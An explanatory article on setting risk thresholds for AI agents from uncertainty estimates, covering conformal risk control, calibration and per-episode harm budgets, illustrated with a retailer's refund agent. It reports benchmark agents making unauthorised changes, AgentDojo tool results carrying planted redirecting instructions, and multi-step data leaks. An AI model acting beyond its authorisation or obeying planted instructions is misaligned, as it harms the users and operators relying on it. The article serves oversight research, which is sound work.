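# Operational risk limits for AI agents derived from the model's own uncertainty estimates

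## What an uncertainty-based action limit is

An uncertainty-based action limit is a rule that lets an AI agent act only if the action's estimated risk is at or below a set threshold. These agents are programs built on large language models that make bookings, change databases and issue irreversible commands, which is why *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) calls estimates of their uncertainty an urgent requirement. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 result about classifiers that may decline to answer for a fixed penalty.

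A system with such a limit has three parts. The agent proposes an action, such as refunding a customer. An estimator attaches an uncertainty estimate to the proposal, meaning any number that people interpret as the chance that the action will fail or do harm. A rule compares this number with a threshold to determine whether the system executes the action, blocks it, or escalates it to a human or a stronger model. Escalation is the usual alternative to executing the action. Blocking suits actions outside the agent's permissions, whatever their estimated risk, and times when no reviewer is available.

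An uncertainty-based action limit needs a score computed before the agent acts, and a good deal of research does not provide one. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tests uncertainty scores on tool-using agents, but computes every score after the run has finished. It warns that success in this test does not establish that acting on a score mid-run would have prevented any harm. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that use uncertainty during a run. Some compare a score with a preset threshold, while others learn through further training when to call a tool or ask a question. The survey finds preset thresholds simple but brittle. An advantage of explicit thresholds is that people can inspect, debate and test them.

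### The rule and the refund agent

The threshold follows from two costs. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of having someone review it. Acting costs *p* × *L* on average and escalating costs *c*, so the agent should act alone when

*p* × *L* ≤ *c*, or equivalently *p* ≤ *c* / *L*.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove the same result in terms of the chance of being right. If the agent's probabilities match the true frequencies, it minimises expected cost by escalating whenever its chance of being right falls below the threshold 1 − *c* / *L*.

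Suppose a retailer's agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day, and a human review costs $5. An ordinary error costs $40, so the agent may act without review when the estimated risk of error is at most 5/40, or 12.5%. A refund with a 3% risk has an expected loss of $1.20 and goes through, while one with a 20% risk has an expected loss of $8 and goes to a person. Twice a week the agent also proposes a bulk refund, for instance to everyone who bought from a faulty batch. A wrong bulk refund costs $50,000, so the limit for those is 5/50,000, or 0.01%.

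The same formula gives two limits that are 1,250 times apart, and the lower one needs a much more accurate estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in the estimate raises expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. Suppose the estimator puts every risk two percentage points too low. The agent then makes ordinary refunds at true risks of up to 14.5%, where the expected loss is $5.80 instead of $5. It makes bulk refunds at true risks of up to 2.01%, where the expected loss is $1,005 instead of $5.

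The retailer would gain little by automating the bulk refunds. About 104 come up in a year, and reviewing them all costs $520, so the retailer should keep doing that unless the evidence for the estimate is very good. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a refund agent among its examples. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, the guide advises that agents hand high-risk decisions such as large refunds to humans. This limit is based on the type of action and doesn't use a probability. Lin and colleagues see limits by action type and limits based on uncertainty as complementary, since a coarse but reliable restriction may cap the worst harm when the fine-grained estimates are inaccurate.

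The derivation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they get one bulk refund in a thousand wrong, a review costs $5 plus an expected loss of $50, and the threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.11%. Researchers call the version that accounts for reviewer errors "learning to defer". The derivation also assumes that both costs are known and fixed, though DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that these costs often are not.

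The simple rule also treats each decision as final, although some errors are easy to undo. Lin and colleagues point out that opening the wrong file is usually harmless, while emailing the wrong person may be irreversible, so two situations with the same chance of failure can call for different handling. They prefer to use intervention advantage, which is the expected utility if someone steps in now minus the expected utility if the agent carries on. The simple rule is the special case in which stepping in means abstaining, and abstaining has a fixed payoff.

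### Where the estimate comes from

The source that takes the least computation is stated confidence, a probability of success that the model gives in words or digits when asked. It adds almost no computation to a step and works even for models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. However, the answer changes with the wording of the question, and current agents tend to be overconfident.

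Using token probabilities requires more access to the model. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each one it might write next. An operator who can see these probabilities can compute the probability of the whole output, or the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over alternatives. The operator can also show the model its own proposed answer and check the probability it assigns to the token "True". All of these measures depend on exact wording, so a model that splits its probability between two wordings of the same decision looks unsure even when it is sure of the decision.

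A third approach is to run the same request several times and measure how often the results agree. If nine samples out of ten propose a refund of $30 and the tenth proposes $300, the agreement is 90%. Ten samples take ten times as much computation as one. Researchers usually group the samples by meaning before counting them, which is manageable for sentences but much harder for actions. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls may return different results once the environment has changed. Agreement also doesn't rule out a consistent mistake, since an agent that misreads the returns policy the same way every time will propose the same wrong refund in all ten samples.

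The remaining source is a posterior or an ensemble. Here the estimator keeps several hypotheses (or several versions of the model), weights each by how well it fits the data, and averages their predictions. The posterior is that set of weights after the data have come in. This has a theoretical attraction, because the entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two terms:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each hypothesis + disagreement between hypotheses.

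The within-hypothesis term reflects ambiguity in the task itself, such as a customer request with two valid readings, which the agent can resolve by asking the customer. The disagreement term reflects ignorance that more information could reduce. But a deployed language model has a single set of parameters, so its disagreement term is always zero, and the formula counts everything the model does not know as ambiguity in the task. Researchers therefore estimate disagreement by other means, such as comparing several lightly fine-tuned copies of the model. Even a perfect posterior over the model's parameters would leave out errors from a faulty tool or a stale database.

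Any of these numbers can lie between 0 and 1 without being a probability of failure. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) warns against equating high entropy with failure or low entropy with correctness, because a model can be confidently wrong. Its method bases escalation on the probability that the agent's answer is right given the signals so far, rather than on the raw signal. Converting a raw signal into that probability requires past cases with known outcomes, which should come from the setting where the agent will work. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* found that several signals transferred unreliably, and it recommends validating them separately for each deployment.

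### Failing at the task and doing harm

Most estimates concern whether the agent will complete its task, since that is what most benchmarks label. The loss *L* in the rule comes from harm, and an agent's risk of causing harm can be very different from its risk of failing the task.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets, and listed the changes the user had authorised for each task. The agents met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs. In 12.8% of those successful runs, they also made an unauthorised change, such as commenting on an internal incident ticket when asked to reply to a customer's email. Some of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first and the benchmark can count the goal as met by default. On the unambiguous tasks the figure was 4.1%, which seems the fairer number to use. Many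 of the unauthorised changes may have been harmless.

Still, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of them and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. An estimator that predicted task success perfectly would assign the two models almost the same average risk. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) also reports frequent safety violations in successful runs by models that control robots.

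For ordinary refunds the distinction hardly matters, because a wrong refund is both the failed task and the $40 loss. It matters for a bulk refund, because the agent can complete the task by paying every customer on the list and also pay a thousand people who were not on it. It can also crash before paying anyone, which fails the task but causes the retailer only some delay.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures harm as the probability that an agent violates a constraint times the expected severity of the violation. It leaves the resulting safety score out of its overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average score.

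### Calibration and discrimination

An estimator is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives each of a set of actions a 90% chance of success, nine in ten of them succeed. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups cases into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its actual success rate, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

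Discrimination is how well the estimate ranks failures above successes. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect.

An estimate can have either property without the other. Suppose 20 of the day's 1,000 refunds are wrong, all of them ordinary, and the estimator gives every refund a risk of 2%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Because 2% is below the 12.5% threshold, the rule lets every refund through, and the errors cost $800. If an estimator picked out the 20 wrong refunds, reviewing them would cost $100. The constant estimate gives only the average failure rate, so it can't help decide which refunds to review.

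An estimator that reports exactly a tenth of the true risk ranks actions perfectly, but the agent never escalates, because even a refund that is certain to be wrong gets an estimate of 10%, which is under the limit. This fault is easier to fix than a constant estimate, because past outcomes show how to rescale the numbers, while rescaling a constant adds no information.

Rare failures make the standard scores misleading. Suppose one bulk refund in a thousand is wrong and the estimator assigns each one zero risk. The expected calibration error is 0.001, which looks excellent, but the true risk is ten times the limit and each bulk refund carries an expected loss of $50. At two bulk refunds a week, the first error would take nearly ten years to appear on average.

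### Who sets the tolerance

To calculate *c* / *L*, someone has to decide which losses to include in *L*. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculated the cost of review from moderators' time and hourly pay, and the cost of a missed error from the revenue lost when customers leave. Both are costs to the company, so the calculation omits the harm a missed post does to anyone who keeps their account.

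If nobody sets a tolerance, the model acts on its own default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and looked for the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. These thresholds, which no retailer had chosen, were about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano.

A company also has to decide how much money its agent's actions may lose in total, and banks have two standard measures for this. Value-at-Risk is the loss that a portfolio has only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. If the refund agent's one-day Value-at-Risk at 99% is $1,200, it should lose more than $1,200 on about one day in a hundred. Expected shortfall is the average loss when losses exceed Value-at-Risk, so it reflects the size of a very rare $50,000 error, which may not change Value-at-Risk at all.

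Regulators often set the limit where the public bears the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

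Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to set such thresholds for AI too. They discuss whether a company should train or release a model, which is a much bigger decision than a refund but also involves comparing an estimate with a limit. They argue that fixing the limit beforehand guards against motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable and helps ensure that people act on the estimates. But they call the estimates "highly unreliable" and conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without being the sole basis of a strict rule. For now, they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do and are easier to evaluate.

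One reason they give is that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate. This applies much more strongly to bulk refunds than to ordinary ones, where the retailer can check its estimates against a thousand outcomes a day. Another reason is that a threshold creates an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, which applies fully to agents. A retailer that pays $5 for every escalation saves money each day that its estimator reads too low, until the first wrong bulk refund.

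## Proofs about thresholds set from labelled past actions

The cost formula *c* / *L* gives a sensible limit only if the estimator's probabilities are right, and a retailer can't assume they are. It can instead choose the threshold by comparing the estimator's scores for past actions with the harm those actions caused. Statisticians have proved bounds on the harm that results from a threshold chosen this way, and most of these proofs hold even if the scores are inaccurate.

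### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced the simplest of these methods. Applied to an agent, it has four steps:

1. Collect *n* past actions that the agent proposed, with the estimator's risk score for each.
2. Label each action harmful or harmless, according to what executing it did or would have done.
3. List some candidate thresholds, from one that blocks everything to one that allows everything. For each, count the harmful actions that score at or below it. These are the harmful executions it would have allowed.
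4. Choose the loosest threshold at which

(harmful executions + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target.

If no threshold passes, the agent executes nothing. The added 1 in the numerator stands for the next action, which the rule treats as harmful because nobody knows its outcome yet. The theorem is that the chance of the next action being both executed and harmful is at most the target.

Suppose the retailer labels 999 ordinary refunds, about a day's worth, and sets a target of 1%. The rule allows nine harmful executions among them, since (9 + 1) / 1,000 is 1%. At $40 per error, wrong refunds will cost at most 40 cents per proposal on average, or about $400 a day.

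For bulk refunds, the retailer wanted a limit of 0.01%. Because of the added 1, it can't meet that limit unless *n* + 1 is at least 10,000. It therefore needs at least 9,999 labelled bulk refunds, which would take 96 years to collect at two a week. With exactly 9,999, the threshold must have let no harmful refunds through.

At $5 per review, the labels also cost $49,995, almost as much as one wrong bulk refund. The amounts are close because a target of *c* / *L* requires at least *L* / *c* − 1 labels, and that many labels at *c* each cost *L* − *c*. A retailer that already reviews every bulk refund pays nothing extra for the labels, but it still has to wait for them.

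The method also works with losses in money, provided there is a maximum loss *B*. The condition becomes (total loss from executions + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target. If the retailer pools both kinds of refund, *B* is $50,000. With 99,999 past refunds and a target of $1 per proposal, past executions can have lost at most $50,000 in total, the equivalent of one wrong bulk refund. The retailer handles that many refunds in about a hundred days, so the method is practical, but it only caps the average loss over all refunds.

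### Why the bound holds

The proof assumes that the *n* past actions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Someone who knew all *n* + 1 labels could pick the loosest threshold at which harmful executions make up no more than the target share of the *n* + 1 actions. This threshold doesn't depend on the order of the actions, and each action is equally likely to be last. At this threshold, the chance that the last action is a harmful execution is therefore the share of harmful executions among all *n* + 1, which is at most the target.

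The retailer can't compute this ideal threshold because it doesn't have the next action's label. Instead, it counts that action as a harmful execution, which gives a threshold at least as strict. A stricter threshold can only remove executions, so the bound still holds.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that the rule is not much stricter than it needs to be. If the cases are independent, the scores are continuous and the target is low enough to constrain the agent, the chance of a harmful execution is at least the target minus 2 / (*n* + 1). With 999 refunds and a 1% target, it lies between 0.8% and 1%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) improves on the rule but still assumes exchangeability. It also requires the model behind the scores to stay fixed, so the retailer can't retrain its estimator on the same refunds that it uses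 to set the threshold.

### On average or with high probability

The bound from conformal risk control holds on average over both the past data and the next case, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). A retailer with an unlucky sample can therefore end up with a threshold that is too loose. With 999 refunds, nine allowed errors and continuous scores, the true rate of harmful executions averages 1% across samples, but it is above 1% in about 46% of samples and above roughly 1.6% in 5% of them.

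Angelopoulos and colleagues' own experiments show a similar spread. In one, a model outlined polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of each polyp that it missed. They used 1,000 images to set a threshold for a target loss of 10%, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data. The loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, and it exceeded the target in many splits. Some of the spread comes from testing each threshold on only 781 images.

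A retailer that sets its threshold once may prefer a bound that holds for nearly every sample. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) proves one for classifiers that can decline to answer. Its algorithm searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range. At each step it counts the errors among the accepted cases and uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper bound on the true error rate. The user chooses δ, the allowed probability that the final guarantee is wrong, and the algorithm divides it equally among the steps.

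They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier that got about 6.5% of them wrong. With δ at 0.1%, the algorithm guaranteed an error rate of at most 1% among accepted images. It accepted 79% of the test images, and the classifier got 0.92% of those wrong.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) generalised the approach in *Learn then Test*. For each candidate threshold, they test the hypothesis that the risk is above the target, and keep the threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis. They can test all *N* thresholds at a significance level of δ / *N* each, or test them at the full δ in an order fixed beforehand and stop at the first hypothesis they fail to reject. In both cases, the probability that every threshold they keep meets the target is at least 1 − δ, so the user can choose the one that leads to the fewest escalations.

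Both high-probability methods assume that cases are drawn independently from one distribution, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability. They also need more data. Even if the retailer tested only one threshold, it would need 29,956 executed bulk refunds, none of them harmful, to show with 95% confidence that at most 0.01% are harmful, and collecting that many would take 288 years.

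### What a bad estimator does

The proof of conformal risk control doesn't depend on what the scores mean, so a bad estimator doesn't break the guarantee, but it does reduce the number of actions the agent can execute.

Suppose 20 of the 999 labelled refunds were wrong and the target is 1%. An estimator that ranks perfectly puts those 20 last, so the rule executes all 979 correct refunds and nine wrong ones, and escalates only 11. With random scores, the tenth wrong refund comes a little before the halfway point on average, so the rule escalates more than half of all refunds. In general, the share of refunds the agent can execute with random scores is about the target divided by the overall rate of harm. At a target of 0.1% that is 5% of refunds, and at 0.01% it is 0.5%. The constant 2% estimate does worse still, because the rule must allow either every refund or none, and it blocks them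 all since allowing them would mean 20 harmful executions.

If an estimator reports a tenth of the true risk, the rule sets a threshold ten times lower, so the same actions are escalated. A retailer therefore can't reduce escalations by scaling down all its estimates, but it could still cheat by labelling doubtful refunds as harmless.

A threshold that blocks every action meets any risk target, so a guarantee means little unless it comes with the share of actions the agent executes. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) therefore jointly bounds the loss among accepted cases, the share of cases accepted, and the net value after a penalty for abstaining.

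### Harm per proposal and harm per executed action

An estimator can also give the lowest risk estimates to the refunds that are wrong. The rule then executes nine of 999 proposed refunds, all of them wrong, and still meets its 1% target, because the bound limits harmful executions as a share of all proposals. If the agent executes 200 of 1,000 proposals, a 1% bound allows up to ten harmful executions, or 5% of those executed.

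*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) calls the average loss per proposal the marginal deployment risk and the average loss per executed case the selective deployment risk. It recommends the first when there is a fixed budget for total losses, and the second when only low-risk cases should go through. The first may be enough for the retailer's finance department, since it caps the expected daily loss. Someone deciding whether to check refunds the agent has already paid would want the second. The two are easy to confuse. For example, *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the per-proposal rule for phone agents but describes a 1% budget as a cap on the harmful share of autonomous actions.

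The proof behind conformal risk control doesn't cover harm counted per executed action, because it requires that tightening the threshold never increases the loss, and this rate can rise. If an agent executes 100 refunds and two are wrong, the rate is 2%. A tighter threshold that blocks 50 correct refunds and neither wrong one raises it to 4%. The original paper shows that for losses that can rise like this, the rule may miss its target by almost any amount.

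The high-probability methods avoid the problem by directly testing the error rate among accepted cases. Bai and Jin offer an alternative whose guarantee holds on average and needs only exchangeability. They use the past data to compute a non-negative number *E* for each proposal, such that *E* times the proposal's unknown loss averages at most 1. Suppose the agent executes only proposals with *E* of at least 1 / α, where α is the target. The executed loss is then at most α × *E* × loss, which averages at most α. This bounds the average loss per proposal. To bound it per executed action, they apply a multiple-testing procedure to the values of *E* across a batch of proposals.

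Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, keeps the idea of a single threshold and adds a penalty for instability. For a target α, he bounds the error rate among accepted cases by

α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[*K*] / (*n* + 1).

*K* is the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when any one case is left out, and E[*K*] is its average. With 999 refunds and an average *K* of five, a 1% target gives a bound of about 2%. Angelopoulos expects *K* to be small when the score ranks cases well, so the quality of the estimator does affect this guarantee.

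### No guarantee for each situation

All these bounds are averages over the situations in which the agent acts. In a typical week the agent proposes 7,000 ordinary refunds and two bulk ones. If it executes both bulk refunds and both are wrong, the retailer loses $100,000, but these two errors make up only 0.03% of proposals and barely count toward a 1% target. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that any minority group of cases can exceed the risk budget while the majority stays within it.

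The retailer can set a separate threshold for each type of refund if it has enough labels for each, but it can't do this for every situation the agent might meet. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that rules this out. Suppose a method uses *n* independent past cases to predict a range for a numerical outcome, such as the dollars an action will lose. Suppose also that, for every distribution of the data and almost every situation *x*, the range contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α given *x*. Then for every distribution, the range has infinite expected length at almost every *x* that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

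This is because, without further assumptions, past cases can't rule out completely different outcomes in a situation that has never come up. For an action limit, blocking the action is the equivalent of an infinitely long range.

Barber and colleagues then try a weaker requirement, that the guarantee hold for every group making up at least a share *s* of cases. An ordinary method meets it if run with a target of α × *s* instead of α, and they prove that no method can do essentially better. Suppose the retailer wants at most 1% harm in every group as large as the bulk refunds. Its overall target is then 1% of 0.03%. Meeting that takes about 350,000 labelled refunds, or 50 weeks of data, without one harmful execution of either kind. Setting a separate threshold for bulk refunds at 1% takes 99 labels, which is also about 50 weeks. Pooling the two kinds therefore saves no time, and its condition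 is harder to meet because the ordinary refunds must also be free of harm.

In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) proves a related result for yes/no outcomes such as harm. It concerns confidence intervals for the probability of an outcome given the situation, which is the *p* in the rule *p* ≤ *c* / *L*. The intervals must be valid for every distribution, though only on average over situations. She shows that if no exact situation has a positive probability of recurring, their average length has a lower bound that doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

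For example, if every ordinary refund had a 2% risk, then by her formula 95% intervals would be at least 20 percentage points wide on average, however many refunds the retailer had labelled. If every bulk refund had a 0.01% risk, the intervals would average at least 0.1 percentage points wide, ten times the limit they are meant to check.

These theorems cover only guarantees that make no assumptions about the distribution. If similar situations carry similar risks, more data will narrow the estimates. But the limit is then only as reliable as that assumption, which is hardest to check where failures are rare.

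### When the agent changes

An agent's policy is the probability that it chooses each action in each situation. When the retailer updates the model or rewrites its instructions, the policy changes, but the labelled refunds still come from the old policy. The limit itself can also change the agent's behaviour. An agent that fails to get a $3,000 bulk refund through may try 75 ordinary refunds of $40 instead, a pattern that never appeared in the labelled data.

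The environment changes as well, partly because of what the agent does. Customers who discover which complaints earn an automatic refund will make those complaints more often. In all these cases the past actions and the next one are no longer exchangeable, and the proofs no longer apply. (Actions within one task also depend on each other, which matters for harm over a whole task.)

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, deal with changes in the policy by limiting how far a new policy can depart from an older one whose average harm is known to be within the target. They cap the new policy's probability for each action at β times the old policy's, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

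Suppose the old policy answers a certain complaint with a $30 refund 80% of the time, store credit 19% of the time and a $300 refund 1% of the time. The new policy would choose them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. With β set to 5, the $300 refund is capped at 5 × 1% = 5%, and the other two stay below their caps. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%, the agent pays $300 in 7.7% of cases instead of 40%. A very small β reproduces the old policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

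To choose β, the method reuses the old policy's labelled actions and weights each one by its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the old policy. In the example, a past $300 refund counts 7.7 times as much as it did under the old policy. The method also adds a worst-case term for the next action, much like the added 1 in conformal risk control. It starts from the most cautious β, raises it until the weighted harm exceeds the target, and keeps the last value that met the target. The agent can compute the probabilities of its own actions under both policies, so it can correct for the change in policy without knowing how customers will respond.

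The resulting bound on expected loss is

α + max(α, *B* − α) × ε,

where *B* is the maximum loss and ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when a single labelled case is replaced. With *B* equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.01, a 1% target becomes a bound of about 2%. A 0.01% target becomes a bound of about 1%, a hundred times higher. For rare harms, the stability of β therefore matters far more than the target.

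The theorem also requires that the old policy is safe, that the mix of situations stays the same, and that each policy can take any action the other can. The operator must be able to compute each policy's action probabilities, which rules out many models available only through a company's interface. The exact weights take too much computation, so the experiments use approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

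Prinster and colleagues tested the method on choosing training data for three prediction tasks, with an artificial constraint on which records were allowed. It kept violations at the 20% target and reduced prediction error, in some cases to below the error without the constraint on the policy. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated biomolecular design task. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

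These experiments show that the method can hold a changing policy to a target, but at failure rates thousands of times higher than the retailer's limit for bulk refunds. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is an average, so it is less informative about whether a particular action is safe. They recommend recalibrating if the mix of situations shifts.

The retailer could use the method to let a new model handle ordinary refunds a little differently from the old one, but not to start automating bulk refunds. If the old policy sent every bulk refund to a person, its probability of paying one without review is zero, so β times that probability is also zero.

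## From a limit on one action to a limit on a whole task

A bulk refund is a chain of actions. The agent reads the supplier's recall notice, finds the affected orders, builds a list of customers, works out the amounts, sends the payments and emails everyone. This can take 50 steps. If the limit allows each step a 0.1% chance of harm, the chance of harm over the whole task can be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%.

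If an agent takes 50 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance that the whole task causes harm depends on how the failures are related. It is 0.1% if the steps always go wrong together, for example because they all rely on the same misread batch number. It is 5% if no task goes wrong at more than one step, because the 50 chances then add up. If the steps are independent, all 50 are harmless with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1%, so the chance of harm is 4.9%. An agent can therefore stay within a 0.1% limit at every step and still cause harm in about one task in twenty.

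### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated task

An operator with a calibrated estimate for each step might multiply the steps' chances of success to get the chance that the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues prove that the result can be too high or too low. In their example, an agent takes two steps, and a single fair coin flip determines both outcomes. Each step succeeds half the time, so an estimator that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 25%. But the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

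For two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the agent gets the customer list right 90% of the time and the amounts right 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, it gets both right 81% of the time. If their correlation is 0.5, it gets both right 85.5% of the time. The figure can range from 80%, if the errors never occur together, to 90%, if they always do.

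When failures are rare, assuming that steps fail independently gives close to the worst case for the whole task. If two steps each succeed 99.9% of the time, the chance that both succeed is between 99.8% and 99.9%, and independence gives 99.8001%. Dependence between steps can therefore make a task much safer than the independent estimate, but only very slightly more dangerous.

With more than two steps, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the answer. There is still an exact formula:

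chance of task success = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₜ,

where *t* is the number of steps and each *q* is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. In the example, *q*₂ is 95%, and 90% × 95% is 85.5%. The difficulty is estimating these conditional chances, since only runs without an earlier failure provide data. If each step has a 10% chance of failing, 1,000 labelled runs leave about 135 clean ones by the start of step 20.

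Lin and colleagues also bound the error from multiplying the steps' ordinary success rates instead of their conditional ones, which assume that every earlier step succeeded. The error is at most the sum of the gaps between the two rates at each step. This bound is useful for short tasks, but over 20 steps with a 90% conditional success rate, it exceeds 100% once the correlation between each step's success and the success of all earlier steps reaches about 0.13.

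In practice, an early error often causes later ones. Errors are then positively correlated, and multiplying the success probabilities of the steps underestimates the chance that the whole task succeeds. This pattern has been observed in agent traces. So if the product of an agent's stated confidences is far too optimistic, positive dependence can't be the explanation, and the operator should check the stated confidences themselves.

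All of this assumes that one failed step makes the whole task fail, which is often false for agents that retry. Suppose a task needs 50 database lookups and each fails 10% of the time. Multiplying the success probabilities gives a 0.5% chance that the task succeeds. If the agent notices each failure and retries once, with the same independent chance of failure, the task succeeds 60% of the time.

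The product holds again if a step counts as successful whenever the task can still succeed after it, but nobody can observe that while the agent is running, and estimating it is the same problem as estimating the task's chance of success. Recovery also helps less with harm than with failure, because some harmful actions can't be undone.

### Harm that no single step contains

The 5% ceiling also assumes that any harm over the task shows up as a harmful step. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and later emails the note outside the organisation. A reviewer looking at one action at a time might label all three harmless, so the step risks would add up to zero even though the agent had leaked the data.

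Labelling the email as harmful doesn't solve the problem if the limit applies to the share of harmful steps. If 30% of 100-step tasks end in a leak, only 0.3% of steps are harmful. Yu and colleagues call this the control-unit mismatch.

They solve this by counting harm over an episode, which is one complete run of a task. They keep a ledger of whether any of five kinds of harm has occurred in the actions executed so far, including privacy leaks and financial actions that an attacker requested. An entry stays even if the agent later repairs the damage. To choose a threshold, they replay logged episodes, stop each one before the first action that scores above the threshold, and check the ledger at that point. They then apply conformal risk control, treating each episode as one case.

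Calibrating the limit on whole episodes removes the need to model how steps depend on each other, because only the episodes have to be exchangeable. However, the limit must not affect the agent's behavior before stopping it. If the limit issues warnings or lets the agent try again, the agent may behave differently than it did in the logs, and the operator needs to collect new episodes under those conditions.

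Tests of the method used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some tool results contain planted instructions meant to redirect the agent. The data were 984 logged episodes from each of two Qwen models, each with 14 billion parameters. Without a limit, harm occurred in 13.3% of Qwen2.5's episodes and 22.5% of Qwen3's.

With a 5% target for harm per step, Qwen2.5's step rate was 2.7%, within the target, but the limit prevented no harm, and 13.3% of episodes still included some. With a 5% target for harm per episode, the episode rate fell to 3.5%. The two results aren't entirely comparable, because the scorer for the step rule saw only the proposed action, while the scorer for the episode rule also saw earlier records.

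The lower rate of harm was expensive. The episode rule stopped about half of Qwen2.5's runs at the 5% target, and 99% of Qwen3's.

How many actions a limit must block depends partly on the information the scorer receives. If that information is the same for a leak and a harmless email, the limit has to treat them the same way. Yu and colleagues prove that when 10% of such emails are leaks and the target is 1%, the limit must block at least 90% of the harmless ones. G-CARB therefore gives the scorer the earlier records that link private data to the proposed action, through a shared identifier or copied text, and leaves out unrelated ones.

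On AgentDojo, the agent finished more tasks when the scorer was given this choice of records instead of the full history, but an equal number of randomly chosen records worked about as well. Using the links did help on a set of 80 leaks and 240 similar harmless episodes that the researchers constructed. Every version stopped all the leaks, but G-CARB stopped none of the harmless episodes, while the full-history version stopped a third and the random-records version stopped two thirds. These episodes contained exactly the kind of link that G-CARB checks for, so real leaks may be harder to catch. A paraphrased secret could escape both its matching rules and the ledger, which nobody has independently audited.

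Counting by episode also turns a 50-step task into one labelled case instead of 50. For bulk refunds with a limit of 0.01%, the retailer still needs 9,999 labelled tasks.

### Dividing a risk budget among the steps

A retailer can also start from the risk it will accept for the whole task and divide it among the steps. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events depend on each other. A 1% limit divided equally over 50 steps allows 0.02% for each. If the estimates of each step's risk are calibrated, their sum is an upper limit on the risk that any step fails, even though multiplying the steps' chances of success may not give the task's chance of success. This limit does not cover harm that arises only from a combination of steps.

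The bound can be very cautious. If the 50 steps always fail together, the task's true risk is only 0.02%, and the agent will escalate far more often than a 1% allowance requires. Splitting the allowance equally can also waste it. If 49 of the steps are lookups that need only 0.001% each, 0.951% remains for the payment. The operator must also fix the maximum number of steps in advance, since an agent that takes 200 steps at 0.02% each could have a total risk of up to 4%.

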